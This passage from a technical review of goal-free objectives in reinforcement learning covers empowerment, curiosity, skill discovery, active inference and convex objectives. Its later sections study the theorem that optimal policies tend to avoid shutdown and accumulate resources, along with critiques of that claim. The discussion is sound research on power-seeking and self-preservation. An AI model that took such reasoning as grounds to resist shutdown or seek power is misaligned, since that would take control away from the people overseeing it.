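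The equation is harder to solve than the ordinary one because the best decoder and the best policy depend on each other. Leibfried and colleagues proved that it still has exactly one solution for the values. Their algorithm finds this solution by running a version of Blahut–Arimoto inside each value update.

In the five-cell world, with the original reward for E, γ at 0.9 and logarithms to base 2, the solutions are:

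| α | β | Value of C | Value of E | Value of N, S and W | Share of time in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 37% |
| 0 | 1 | 16.4 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 13% |

As β rises, C becomes the most valuable cell. But the agent doesn't settle there, because this equation rewards effective empowerment. In the last row, an agent in C stays only 32% of the time and goes to each outer cell 17% of the time.

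Leibfried and colleagues describe a second approach, which first computes how much control the agent has in each state and then adds this amount to the reward. With one-step empowerment, staying in E earns 1 + β per step and staying in C earns 2.32β. The agent abandons the task and stays in C once β exceeds about 0.76.

Leibfried and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated robots. Empowerment sped up early learning on three pendulum tasks and some harder ones, such as controlling a humanoid, but it didn't always improve on a strong standard method. The researchers expected this, since a task may give high rewards in states where the agent has little control.

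One way to avoid the conflict is to use empowerment only for guidance. Mohamed and Rezende mention that it could be the potential in potential-based shaping, which would leave the optimal policy for the task unchanged. In the five-cell world, with one-step empowerment as the potential, the agent would get a bonus for moving from N to C but would still end in E.

Sometimes the designer wants empowerment to change the policy. Daubt and Redder multiply the task reward by a measure of how much space a drone can reach without crashing:

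r = r_task × log(c × reachable volume)

A smaller c makes the agent more cautious. The reachable volume depends on speed as well as position, since a fast drone near a wall can't avoid hitting it. If the horizon is too long, every simulated path may end in a crash, and if it is too short, the measure reveals little about danger. Daubt and Redder set the horizon to the time the drone needs to stop from its maximum speed.

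On 100 randomly varied maps, the drone trained on the task reward alone succeeded 82% of the time and took 6.56 seconds on average to pass the obstacle. With c set to 0.5, the success rate was 99% and the average time was 7.63 seconds. Daubt and Redder compared their reward only with the plain task reward, under which a crash ended the run but carried no penalty, so the result doesn't show that empowerment works better than an explicit penalty for crashing.

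## Curiosity, diversity and other objectives that name no task

An agent that maximises empowerment goes where its actions have the most influence, but it has no particular reason to find out how the rest of its world works. Other goal-free objectives reward an agent for being surprised, learning, visiting many states, or developing behaviours that an observer can tell apart.

Most of the alternatives to empowerment change as the agent learns. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that empowerment depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions. The agent's policy and knowledge don't affect it, so in an unchanging world the empowerment of N is the same after a million steps as after one.

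### Surprise, information and progress

The simplest kind of curious agent learns a model that predicts the next state, and its reward is the size of the model's error:

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

Here f(s, a) is the predicted state and s′ is the actual one. Another version uses the surprisal, −log p(s′ | s, a), which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. Both versions reward the agent for reaching states that it has seldom visited or where events are hard to predict. They depend on what the agent has learned, because the errors shrink as the model improves.

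Information gain measures how much an observation o changes the agent's beliefs about θ, the unknown rules of its environment:

information gain = D(p(θ | o) ‖ p(θ))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the observation. This objective favours experiments that are likely to change those beliefs, so it depends on what the agent already believes.

Computing information gain exactly is hard when the model is a large neural network. Learning progress is a cheaper substitute, which rewards the drop in prediction error after the model is updated:

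r = e(s, a; old model) − e(s, a; new model)

It favours things that are neither mastered nor hopeless, and it depends on both what the agent knows and how quickly it learns.

### Many states or many skills

An agent can also aim to spread its time over as many states as possible. If d(s) is the visitation distribution, the objective is its entropy:

H(S) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

State entropy depends on the policy and the environment, but not on what the agent knows. In the five-cell world, the random policy already achieves the maximum of 2.32 bits, because it visits all five cells equally often. An agent that stays in C to maximise its one-step empowerment has a state entropy of 0. Conversely, an agent that must always move forward on a one-way circular track of 100 cells has a state entropy of 6.64 bits and an empowerment of 0.

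Skill discovery trains a set of skills, each with a label z as before, to visit different states. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) maximises

I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z)

The first term is large when one can tell from a state which skill led there. The second makes each skill act as randomly as it can, which encourages exploration. *ELSIM* (2020) describes the training procedure: the agent picks a label at random, follows that skill, and trains a discriminator to guess the label from the resulting states. The skill's reward rises with the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label:

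r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Suppose an agent in C has five equally likely skills, and each one goes to a different cell and stays there. The discriminator always assigns probability 1 to the correct skill, so each step earns log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If two of the skills went to E, the discriminator would assign each of them probability 1/2 there, and each would earn 1.32 bits per step. The reward for one skill therefore depends on what the others do.

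*Diversity is All You Need* tested this on simulated robots with no task reward. The robots learned skills such as walking and jumping, and in several standard benchmarks one of the skills solved the task.

### A screen that shows random noise

Suppose W contains a screen with four pixels. At every step, each pixel is black or white with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent always knows its position, and in W it also sees the picture. There are 16 possible pictures, so each new one carries 4 bits.

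| Objective | Depends on | Effect of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (surprisal) | what the agent has learned | 4 bits of reward per step, forever |
| Information gain about the rules | what the agent believes | 1.1 bits at first, 0.13 after 20 looks, 0.014 after 200 |
| Learning progress | what the agent has learned and how it updates | fades if the progress is measured well |
| Entropy of visited states | the policy | the agent spends 80% of its time in W |
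| Skill discovery | the whole set of skills | none |
| Empowerment | the environment, actions and sensor | none |

Even a perfect model can't reduce the surprisal below 4 bits, so an agent rewarded for prediction error stays in W. The figures for information gain are for an agent that starts with no idea how often each pixel is black and then sees black and white equally often. After 200 looks it knows the frequencies well, so it learns almost nothing from another picture. For state entropy, W counts as 16 states, one for each picture, while each of the other four cells counts as one.

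It is easy to mismeasure learning progress, for example by testing the model on the same observation it has just trained on. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in each picture, and the model predicts 0.5. The pixel turns out to be white, and an update moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The error on that pixel falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent receives a reward for progress, although its prediction for the next picture is now slightly worse on average.

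The screen doesn't affect empowerment. The agent in W can still only stay there or go to C, so its one-step empowerment remains 1 bit. The picture also doesn't reveal the agent's skill, so it adds nothing to the reward for skill discovery.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes this case from one in which the agent's own actions trigger the noise. If the picture changes only when the agent walks into a wall in W, the agent can choose between a new picture, the old picture and C. This raises its one-step empowerment there to 1.47 bits. Adding more pictures can't raise it above log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because the agent can't choose which new picture appears. One-step empowerment in C is still 2.32 bits, so an agent that seeks to maximize it still goes there.

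### Curiosity without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game score or a signal that a run had ended, since that signal can reveal the task. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, so the model predicted a summary of each image instead. The summary came either from a fixed random network or from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it.

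Curious agents scored higher than randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games with the trained summary and in 70% with the random summary. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

Beating random play is a low standard, and the results may reflect how games are designed as much as the value of curiosity. Losing a life usually sends the player back to a familiar starting point, where little is surprising. Game designers also tend to introduce new scenes as the player progresses. A curious agent could do worse than a random one when exploring had little to do with scoring, or when it explored inefficiently.

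Burda and colleagues also tested how noise affects a curious agent. The agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms and received a reward only at the end. Without curiosity it never found the goal, but with a curiosity bonus it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television and let the agent switch it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal reliably.

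*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both prediction-error rewards and the first remedy for this problem, learning progress, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) suggests using the prediction error as a potential, as in the reward shaping described earlier. The agent then gains a reward when it turns to the television and loses it when it turns away, so it earns nothing by continuing to watch.

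Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the model's total improvement on everything the agent has visited. If we add up the changes in error on one transition from the visit until training ends, the intermediate errors cancel. What remains is

r = error now − error at the end of training

For noise, the current and final errors soon become equal and the reward disappears. The final error isn't available in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. Setting the final error to 0 gives the ordinary prediction-error reward. Replacing it with the error after a single update gives learning progress.

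The test used a 30-by-30 grid where every cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half always show the same picture, while cells in the other half show new noise on every visit. The table shows the model's average error on the predictable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Reward for exploration | Final error |
|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |
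| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Novelty of the agent's position, judged by a network | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Novelty of the picture, judged by a network | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned nothing useful about the predictable half. The agent rewarded for learning progress did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to measuring progress from one noisy picture at a time. Random movement is hard to beat here because the grid has no obstacles. They haven't yet tested the critic in larger environments.

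Hou and colleagues repair learning progress differently. They use a second network to predict the old model's average error, and reward the agent if the current model does better. For Gaussian noise of constant size, they proved that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. A reward based on a single old error lacks this property, since it can be negative even when the agent has learned something. In noisy mazes their agent explored more states than agents using earlier methods, and in Atari games it scored higher.

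### A toy that the agent never leaves

Control can also trap an agent. Suppose N has a lamp that the agent can see from everywhere. The lamp glows red, green or blue, and walking into each of the three walls at N selects a different colour. Suppose also that a corridor of 100 cells leads away from E.

In two steps from N, the agent can produce nine different observations: N or C with any of the three colours, and E, S or W with the present colour. Two-step empowerment is therefore 3.17 bits in N, compared with 3 bits in C and 2.32 bits in most of the corridor. An agent that maximises two-step empowerment settles in N and never explores the corridor. Looking 50 steps ahead doesn't change this, because N still has the highest empowerment.

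An agent that maximises state entropy would spend less than 1% of its time in N. An agent rewarded for prediction error or learning progress would get no more reward from the lamp once it could predict the colours.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls this failure "camping on a toy" and compares it to being hooked on a computer game, which also gives immediate and predictable feedback. Two agents can also become each other's toys. If one always echoes the other's messages, the sender fully controls what it hears next, although the messages mean nothing.

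The review finds a similar trap for information gain about the present state of the world. An agent that throws a fair die gains log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, from seeing how it landed, however often the agent has thrown it before. The noise screen would be just as attractive to an agent rewarded for learning the current picture. Information gain fades only when it concerns something that stays the same, such as how often each pixel is black.

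Skill discovery can also leave an agent near where it started. Five skills that end in the five original cells earn 2.32 bits per step, and five skills spread along the corridor would earn no more, even after reaching their destinations. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes the same criticism of mutual information, which can rank two sets of skills equally even though one explores much better. The paper's modified objective led to better exploration than earlier methods. A robot can also satisfy the discriminator by waving its arms in a different pattern for each skill.

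Combining objectives can help. A novelty reward, for example, can draw the skills away from the starting point. But *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* argues that no change to the agent alone is likely to remove the trap, and proposes limiting the agent's energy. When energy runs low, the agent's actions become less reliable and its empowerment falls, so it has to leave its toy to find food. The review proposes experiments to test this but has no results yet. Limited energy would also make the agent's behaviour depend on where the designer puts the food.

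### Active inference and constrained entropy

Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that several of these objectives are ways of maximising entropy under a constraint. Empowerment fits because the mutual information between actions A and observations O is H(O) − H(O | A), so the agent seeks observations that are varied but determined by its actions.

Maximum occupancy, another objective Kiefer considers, rewards an agent for varied actions and varied results. Its value is the expected discounted sum of

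α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, a)

where α and β are weights. Such an agent avoids death because a dead agent has no more actions to choose from. Kiefer objects that this works only because the simulations treat death as a state in which nothing varies. Physically, a decaying body moves towards higher entropy, so death ought to attract the agent. The simulations avoid this by assuming from the start that the agent remains separate from its environment, which is a hidden requirement to survive.

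When β is negative, the agent prefers predictable results, so maximum occupancy approximates empowerment. The approximation is rough because the agent's action entropy can be as high in N as in C, even though four of the five actions in N have the same effect.

An agent with a positive weight β is also drawn to the noise screen, one with a negative β avoids it, and one with a β of 0 is indifferent to it. We can therefore predict little about how an agent that maximises entropy under a constraint will behave until we know the constraint.

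Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, also fits Kiefer's scheme. The agent has a distribution P(o) over the observations it prefers, such as a normal body temperature. It favours policies π with a low expected free energy:

G = D(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

The first term, risk, measures how far the observations the agent expects under a policy, Q(o | π), are from the ones it prefers. The second, ambiguity, measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state. According to work by Friston and colleagues that Kiefer discusses, empowerment is the special case in which all policies are equally risky.

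The preferred observations work much like a reward, so active inference as a whole is not goal-free. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) separates these preferences from the rest of the objective, which consists of a penalty for ambiguity and a reward for information gain about the rules of the environment. If the picture on the noise screen is not part of the state, each look adds a penalty of 4 bits for ambiguity and a reward of at most 1.1 bits for information, so the agent avoids the screen.

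Biehl and colleagues also show that the remaining part can be replaced. The same methods for forming beliefs and choosing actions work with empowerment, with information gain alone, or with predictive information, which is the mutual information between earlier and later sensor readings. A designer can therefore use active inference as a general method for choosing actions without committing to one objective.

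### Goals that the agent chooses

The objectives so far reward the agent directly. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent use such an objective to choose its own goals. Each possible goal is a state g that gives a reward of 1 when the agent is there. The agent picks the goal with the highest expected prediction error:

U(g) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V(g) − V̂(g)

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, V(g) is the true value of pursuing the goal and V̂(g) is the agent's current estimate. The sum simplifies because the intermediate estimates cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping.

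Suppose an agent in C considers E as a goal and estimates its value as 0. If the agent can reach E and stay there, the true value is 10, so the expected prediction error is also 10. Once the agent has learned this, the error is 0 and it chooses another goal, perhaps the far end of the corridor. The error is also 0 for a goal that the agent can't reach and already values at 0. An agent that maximised value instead would keep choosing a goal it could easily reach.

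The sign of the error matters at the noise screen. Suppose the goal is to see an all-white picture, which appears one time in 16. With γ at 0.9, staying in W has a value of 0.625. After the agent has learned this value, its error is about +0.94 when the picture appears and −0.06 when it doesn't. These average to 0, so the agent no longer receives any reward on average for pursuing the goal. If it were rewarded for the absolute value of the error instead, it would still receive about 0.12 per step.

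Gershman connects the proposal to children's play. In one experiment, children asked to fetch a pencil usually took one within easy reach, but children asked to play a game to get a pencil tended to choose one they had to jump for. Jumping has a less predictable result, so it can teach children more about their own abilities. An agent that seeks learning progress would also fit this result, so the experiment doesn't show that expected prediction error is the explanation.

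In practice, it is difficult for the agent to predict which goals will turn out better than it expects. It needs a second estimate of V(g) besides V̂(g), and if that estimate were reliable, the agent could use it to correct V̂(g). Gershman says the framework is not yet a complete algorithm, and leaves open how well it would work with a very large number of possible goals.

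## Whether goal-free objectives can be written as rewards

An agent that chooses its own goals, as Gershman proposes, still pursues each one through an ordinary reward of 1 for being in the goal state. Whether a goal-free objective can itself be written as a reward depends on the objective and on how much the designer knows about the environment.

### Paying out empowerment as a reward

In a fixed environment, each state has a fixed empowerment, so a designer can calculate these values once and use them as a Markov reward. In the five-cell world, one-step empowerment gives a reward of 2.32 for each step that ends in C and 1 for each step that ends in an outer cell. With γ at 0.9, staying in C gives a discounted return of 23.2 and staying in E gives 10. The agent therefore stays in C, whereas the task reward would send it to E.

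A reader couldn't tell from the numbers that they came from a calculation about control. Because the run never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward and then dividing by 1.32 doesn't change the ranking of policies. This gives a reward of 1 for C and 0 for every other cell, which a designer who only wanted the agent in the middle could also have written.

The same holds for the modal goals that Skalse and Abate describe, such as always being able to return to the start. In their definition, the reward for such a goal can depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as the state and action. Those probabilities are fixed in any one environment, so the reward there varies only with the state and action. Skalse and Abate don't discuss empowerment, but it fits their definition because the transition probabilities determine it for a given sensor, set of actions and horizon.

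Effective empowerment can't be written as a Markov reward, even in a single known environment. It is 0 for an agent that always takes the same action in the same cell, and every Markov reward has an optimal policy that acts this way.

### The same walk past two boxes

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over histories that doesn't depend on the environment. Empowerment isn't a goal in this sense, as Klyubin and colleagues' example of a grid with a box shows.

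If the agent sees the box and walks past without touching it, its observations and actions are the same whether the box is fixed or pushable, but its empowerment differs. Beside a fixed box, walking into it has the same effect as staying put, so the agent has four distinguishable results within one step and its empowerment is 2 bits. Beside a pushable box, it has five results and its empowerment is 2.32 bits.

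Any utility function over histories must give the two walks the same value, and any reward computed from the history must be the same for both, even if it uses the full history. This conclusion is in neither paper, but it follows from combining their definitions. Empowerment here falls outside the definition of a goal to which the five axioms apply, rather than violating one of them.

Like other modal goals, empowerment can need a new reward function when the environment changes. On the slippery floor described earlier, an agent that seeks one-step empowerment should stay in a dead end, but a reward of 1 for C, which was correct on the dry floor, still sends it to C.

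A designer can fix this by adding the condition of the floor to the state and making the reward depend on it. That works for a few possible environments, provided someone calculates the empowerment in each. For an unknown environment, the designer has to supply the rule for calculating empowerment instead of the resulting numbers.

The agent may also have to estimate its empowerment, and this estimate can depend on its history alone. Two agents with the same learning method and the same history will make the same estimate as they walk past the box. If one of them then pushes the box and sees it move, its estimate will rise. A reward with enough memory can express this estimate, and methods such as Mohamed and Rezende's use it as the reward in practice. But the agent will pursue the estimate even when it is wrong.

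### Objectives that a mixture satisfies best

Under a Markov reward, an agent's expected return is linear in its visitation distribution, as shown in the discussion of hackable proxies, but entropy is nonlinear in that distribution. Suppose every run ends in one of two places, L or R, and the agent goes to L with probability p. The entropy of the end state is 0 if p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when p is one half, so under an entropy objective choosing evenly is strictly better than any other policy.

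Under a reward, the even mix can at most tie with always going to the place with the higher reward, just as it could at most tie with the best single move in rock-paper-scissors. Memory of the current run doesn't help either, because each run has only one end state, which isn't enough to tell how evenly the agent divides its runs.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study problems in which the agent minimises a convex function of the visitation distribution. A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points is never above the same mixture of its values at those points. This class includes maximising entropy, because negative entropy is convex. It also includes imitating how often an expert visits each state and some problems with constraints on averages. They use the entropy example to prove that some objectives in the class cannot be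 expressed by any fixed reward function.

A reward that changes during training gets round this limit. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, build up a mixture of policies by repeating four steps:

1. Estimate the visitation distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Set the reward for each state to the gradient of the objective, which is the rate at which the objective would rise if the agent visited that state slightly more. For entropy this is −log₂ d(s), apart from a constant that makes no difference.
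3. Find a nearly optimal policy for this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of the earlier policies by 1 − η.

At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it to the end. Suppose η is 0.1 and the first policy always goes to L:

| Policies added | Share of runs ending in L | Reward for L | Reward for R | Entropy (bits) |
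|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | unlimited | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.46 | 1.88 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.997 |
| 7 | 48% | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.999 |

The first seven additions go to R, because R is the rarer end state and has the higher reward. The eighth goes to L. From then on the share stays between about 47% and 53%, and a smaller η would narrow the range. Every policy in the mixture is predictable, so it has no entropy of its own.

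The unlimited reward in the first row causes problems in theory as well as in practice. For objectives whose gradients change smoothly, Hazan and colleagues proved a bound on the number of rounds that doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth where a state has no visits, so they use a smoothed version, and the bound then grows with the number of states. With two states and a permitted shortfall of 0.1 nats, the bound is about 340,000 rounds, whereas the example gets that close after four.

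Zahavy and colleagues describe the method as a game between a player who picks a policy and a player who sets costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The game rests on an identity that holds for well-behaved convex functions f:

f(d) = max [λ · d − f*(λ)], over all costs λ

The function f*, called the conjugate of f, depends only on the costs λ. For any fixed λ, the bracket is therefore linear in d, so the first player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ and can use any algorithm that solves such problems. Hazan and colleagues' method is the version in which the first player finds the best policy for the current costs and the second sets the costs to the gradient of f at the average of the earlier distributions.

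The solution is the average of the policies from the whole game. Finding the right costs and then training one policy on them isn't enough. In the example, the right costs for L and R are equal, so going to L every time does as well under them as the even mix. Reward is "enough" here in the sense that a reward-maximising algorithm can solve the problem, but it needs a series of rewards, each of which depends on what the agent has done so far.

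This guarantee doesn't cover skill discovery. As Zahavy and colleagues show, the mutual information between skills and states is a convex function, but skill discovery maximises it instead of minimising it. Suppose an agent has two skills, each of which can go to cell N or cell E. Either arrangement that sends them to different cells is optimal. A fixed reward that makes both arrangements optimal must have the same value at N and E for each skill, so sending both skills to N is optimal too. The designer could instead reward the first skill for reaching N and the second for reaching E. This would produce two different skills, but the designer would have chosen the goals that the agent was supposed to find.

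### Rewards that depend on what the agent knows

Curiosity is hard to write as a reward for a different reason. An agent that watches the noise screen in W learns less and less about the pixels, so its reward should fall. But its position and action are the same each time, and the picture could be the same too, so no function of these can give the right reward every time.

This problem is easier to solve than the one with the box. If the agent's initial beliefs and learning rule are fixed, its history determines what it knows. The designer can then use the total information gained over a history as its utility, and this satisfies the four axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues derive from those axioms a reward equal to the change in utility at each step, which here is the information gained at that step.

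The fifth axiom fails because looking at the screen makes further looks less valuable, so the agent's past can reverse its ranking of what to do next. Suppose the agent could gain 0.5 bits by examining another object. At first it should prefer the screen, which offers 1.1 bits, but after 20 looks, when another look would yield only 0.13 bits, it should prefer the other object.

Including the agent's beliefs in the state makes the reward Markov again. For an agent with a large neural network, the state would have to contain every weight. The change also moves part of the agent into the environment, where the reward comes from. If an agent rewarded for prediction error could influence its own learning, it would have a reason to learn slowly, because an accurate model would end its reward.

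### Three senses of "goal-free"

Calling an objective "goal-free" can mean at least three things: the designer hasn't specified a task, the agent has no preference among outcomes, or the agent has no objective at all.

| Agent | Task named? | Outcomes preferred? | Any objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for being in E | yes | E | yes |
| Seeks one-step empowerment | no | C, once the world is known | yes |
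| Maximises the entropy of its visits | no | no single cell, but an even spread | yes |
| Chooses every action at random | no | no | no |

Empowerment is goal-free in the first sense because C doesn't appear in its formula. If the passages had met in E, the agent would have gone to E. But once the environment is fixed, an agent that seeks one-step empowerment prefers C as strongly as if it were rewarded for being there. Only the random agent is goal-free in the third sense.

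Even the first sense needs care, because the designer chooses the sensor, the actions and the horizon. Suppose a designer who wants the agent in E never mentions a task and changes only these. First, the designer replaces the position sensor with one that detects only whether the agent is in E. Then the designer adds a sixth action, which switches a lamp on or off but works only in E, and lets the agent see the lamp. One-step empowerment changes as follows:

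| What the agent can sense and do | C | E | N, S and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses its position | 2.32 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Senses only whether it is in E | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Also has the lamp | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

The formula is the same in all three rows. With the second sensor, empowerment ranks the cells in the same order as the optimal values of the task reward. With the lamp, an agent that seeks empowerment goes to E and stays there.

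The horizon matters in a similar way. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze, the highest two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits, the same as on open ground, so walls do not reduce empowerment in the best cells at this range. Over five steps, the highest value is 5.52 bits, compared with 5.93 on open ground. A short horizon leads the agent to the nearest open space, while a longer one favours cells that are well connected to the rest of the maze.

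A designer who chooses a sensor still tells the agent less about what to do than one who writes a task reward. The sensor determines which differences count, but not which outcomes are good. In Crafter, for example, the researchers told their agent that its inventory mattered, but not what to collect. The lamp example shows that little separates the two approaches when the designer already knows the environment and chooses the sensor and actions accordingly.

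### Control as preparation for an unnamed goal

An agent with no task may receive one later. Suppose someone picks one of the five cells at random, and the agent must be in that cell after exactly one step. The agent always succeeds from C, but from E it can reach only E and C, so it succeeds in 2 cases out of 5. It does no better from the other dead ends.

In a deterministic world, this chance of success is directly linked to empowerment 𝓔. The agent can reach 2 to the power 𝓔 different cells, so with five equally likely targets its chance is

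2^𝓔 / 5

This gives 1 for C, where 𝓔 is log₂ 5, and 0.4 for a dead end, where 𝓔 is 1. Seeking empowerment is then the same as preparing for a target the agent knows nothing about.

When actions are noisy, higher empowerment no longer guarantees a better chance of reaching a random target. On the slippery floor, an action in C has its intended result 60% of the time, so the agent reaches a random target from C with probability 0.6. From a dead end, the probability is still 0.4. But the empowerment of C is only 0.55 bits, against 1 bit for a dead end, so an agent that seeks empowerment would wait in a dead end, where it would be less likely to reach its target. C has lower empowerment because empowerment measures how reliably the agent can send a signal through its actions, and in C the agent reaches whichever of the five targets it aims for only 60% of the time.

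### Power as average achievable value

One way to avoid this mismatch is to average over possible rewards directly. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the average return that an agent could achieve from it if it acted optimally for each reward function:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[v∗(s) − R(s)]

The formula averages over a probability distribution of reward functions R, and v∗ is the optimal value for each R. It subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no control over starting there. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

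Suppose the reward for each of the five cells is an independent random number between 0 and 1. From C, the agent can move straight to the cell with the highest reward and stay there. The highest of five such numbers is 5/6 on average, so the power of C is 0.833 whatever the discount factor. From a dead end, the agent may have to spend a step in C first:

| Discount factor γ | Power of C | Power of each outer cell |
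|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.729 |
| 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.809 |
| close to 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

C's advantage in power disappears as the agent becomes more patient, much as its advantage in empowerment disappears when the horizon grows from one step to two. Turner and colleagues proved that if two states can reach each other in one step, their powers differ by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. When γ is 0.9, this limit is 0.1, and the actual difference is 0.024.

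Turner and colleagues argue that their measure, power, suits reinforcement learning better than empowerment does. Power uses the discount factor instead of an arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment alternates between values as the horizon grows, depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, while power converges. In another, the agent can reach the same number of final positions from two states, but only one state lets it choose an intermediate position independently. The two states differ in power, although they have the same empowerment over the last observation. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment measured over whole trajectories might handle such cases.

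Power averages over goals, so no one has to name a single goal, but someone still has to decide how likely each goal is by choosing a distribution over reward functions. For example, if the agent's reward were certain to be in E, E would have the highest possible power.

### When most rewards favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues count permutations to avoid choosing one distribution. For any reward function, they list every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, on every such list, at least as many entries count for it as against it.

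They then compare the visitation patterns available from two states, s and s′. If swapping the labels of some pairs of states can turn every pattern available from s′ into one available from s, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions, at every discount factor. A related theorem applies when two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't enter in any other way. If one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, entering the larger region is optimal for most reward functions.

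Suppose one branch of a fork leads to a single state where the agent is shut down, and the other leads to three cells, any of which it can stay in. A very patient agent should end up wherever the reward is highest. If the four rewards all differ, the highest is in one of the three cells in three quarters of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that such policies also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

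The theorems assume finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and an exactly optimal policy. The relabelling condition is also strict, and irregular noise can violate it. Optimal policies also don't always lead to the states with the most power. In one of the paper's examples with random rewards, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the second action is optimal twice as often. The first state gives access to an extra destination, but going through that state is a detour unless the extra destination is the best one.

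Alex Turner, who led this work, later argued that trained agents don't generally optimise reward, and he now considers optimal policies a misleading model of AI systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the original argument to decision-makers that need not be optimal, including some that learn by interacting with their environment.

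### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the counts are of little use for predicting what any agent will do. An agent maximises its own reward function, not its permutations. A reward function that favours shutdown may have many permutations that favour staying on, but an agent with the original function is no less willing to shut down because of them.

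His Dreamland example challenges the counting itself. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can count sheep in many different ways. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then keep agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, we give up the assumption that every assignment of rewards to states counts equally, which is what made shutdown look unlikely.

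Empowerment has the same weakness. The three-colour lamp in N kept an agent there because each colour counted as a separate outcome. Both measures depend on how finely the designer divides the world into states, and neither accounts for which differences matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice because designers try to specify good rewards.

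Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that is well placed to achieve its goals could just as well want to save whales. To predict that an agent will take power from people, we would need to know how much it values what it would damage in the process.

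In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a weaker claim. He drops the assumption that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards and considers any agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes. He models ignorance about the agent's goals partly by assuming that every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any of its permutations. Under these assumptions, he concludes that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no measure of power with this property can rank every pair of options. When the measure can't rank two options, we need to know something about the agent's goals to predict which it will choose.

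The slippery floor is an example. If the target may be any of the five cells, the agent should wait in C, where its chance of success is 60%, compared with 40% in N. If the target is always N or C, it should wait in N, where it is certain to succeed. On the dry floor, the agent can wait in C whatever the target is, because it can reliably reach every cell from there. Tarsney similarly expects power to be a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

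## Empowering a person whose goal is unknown

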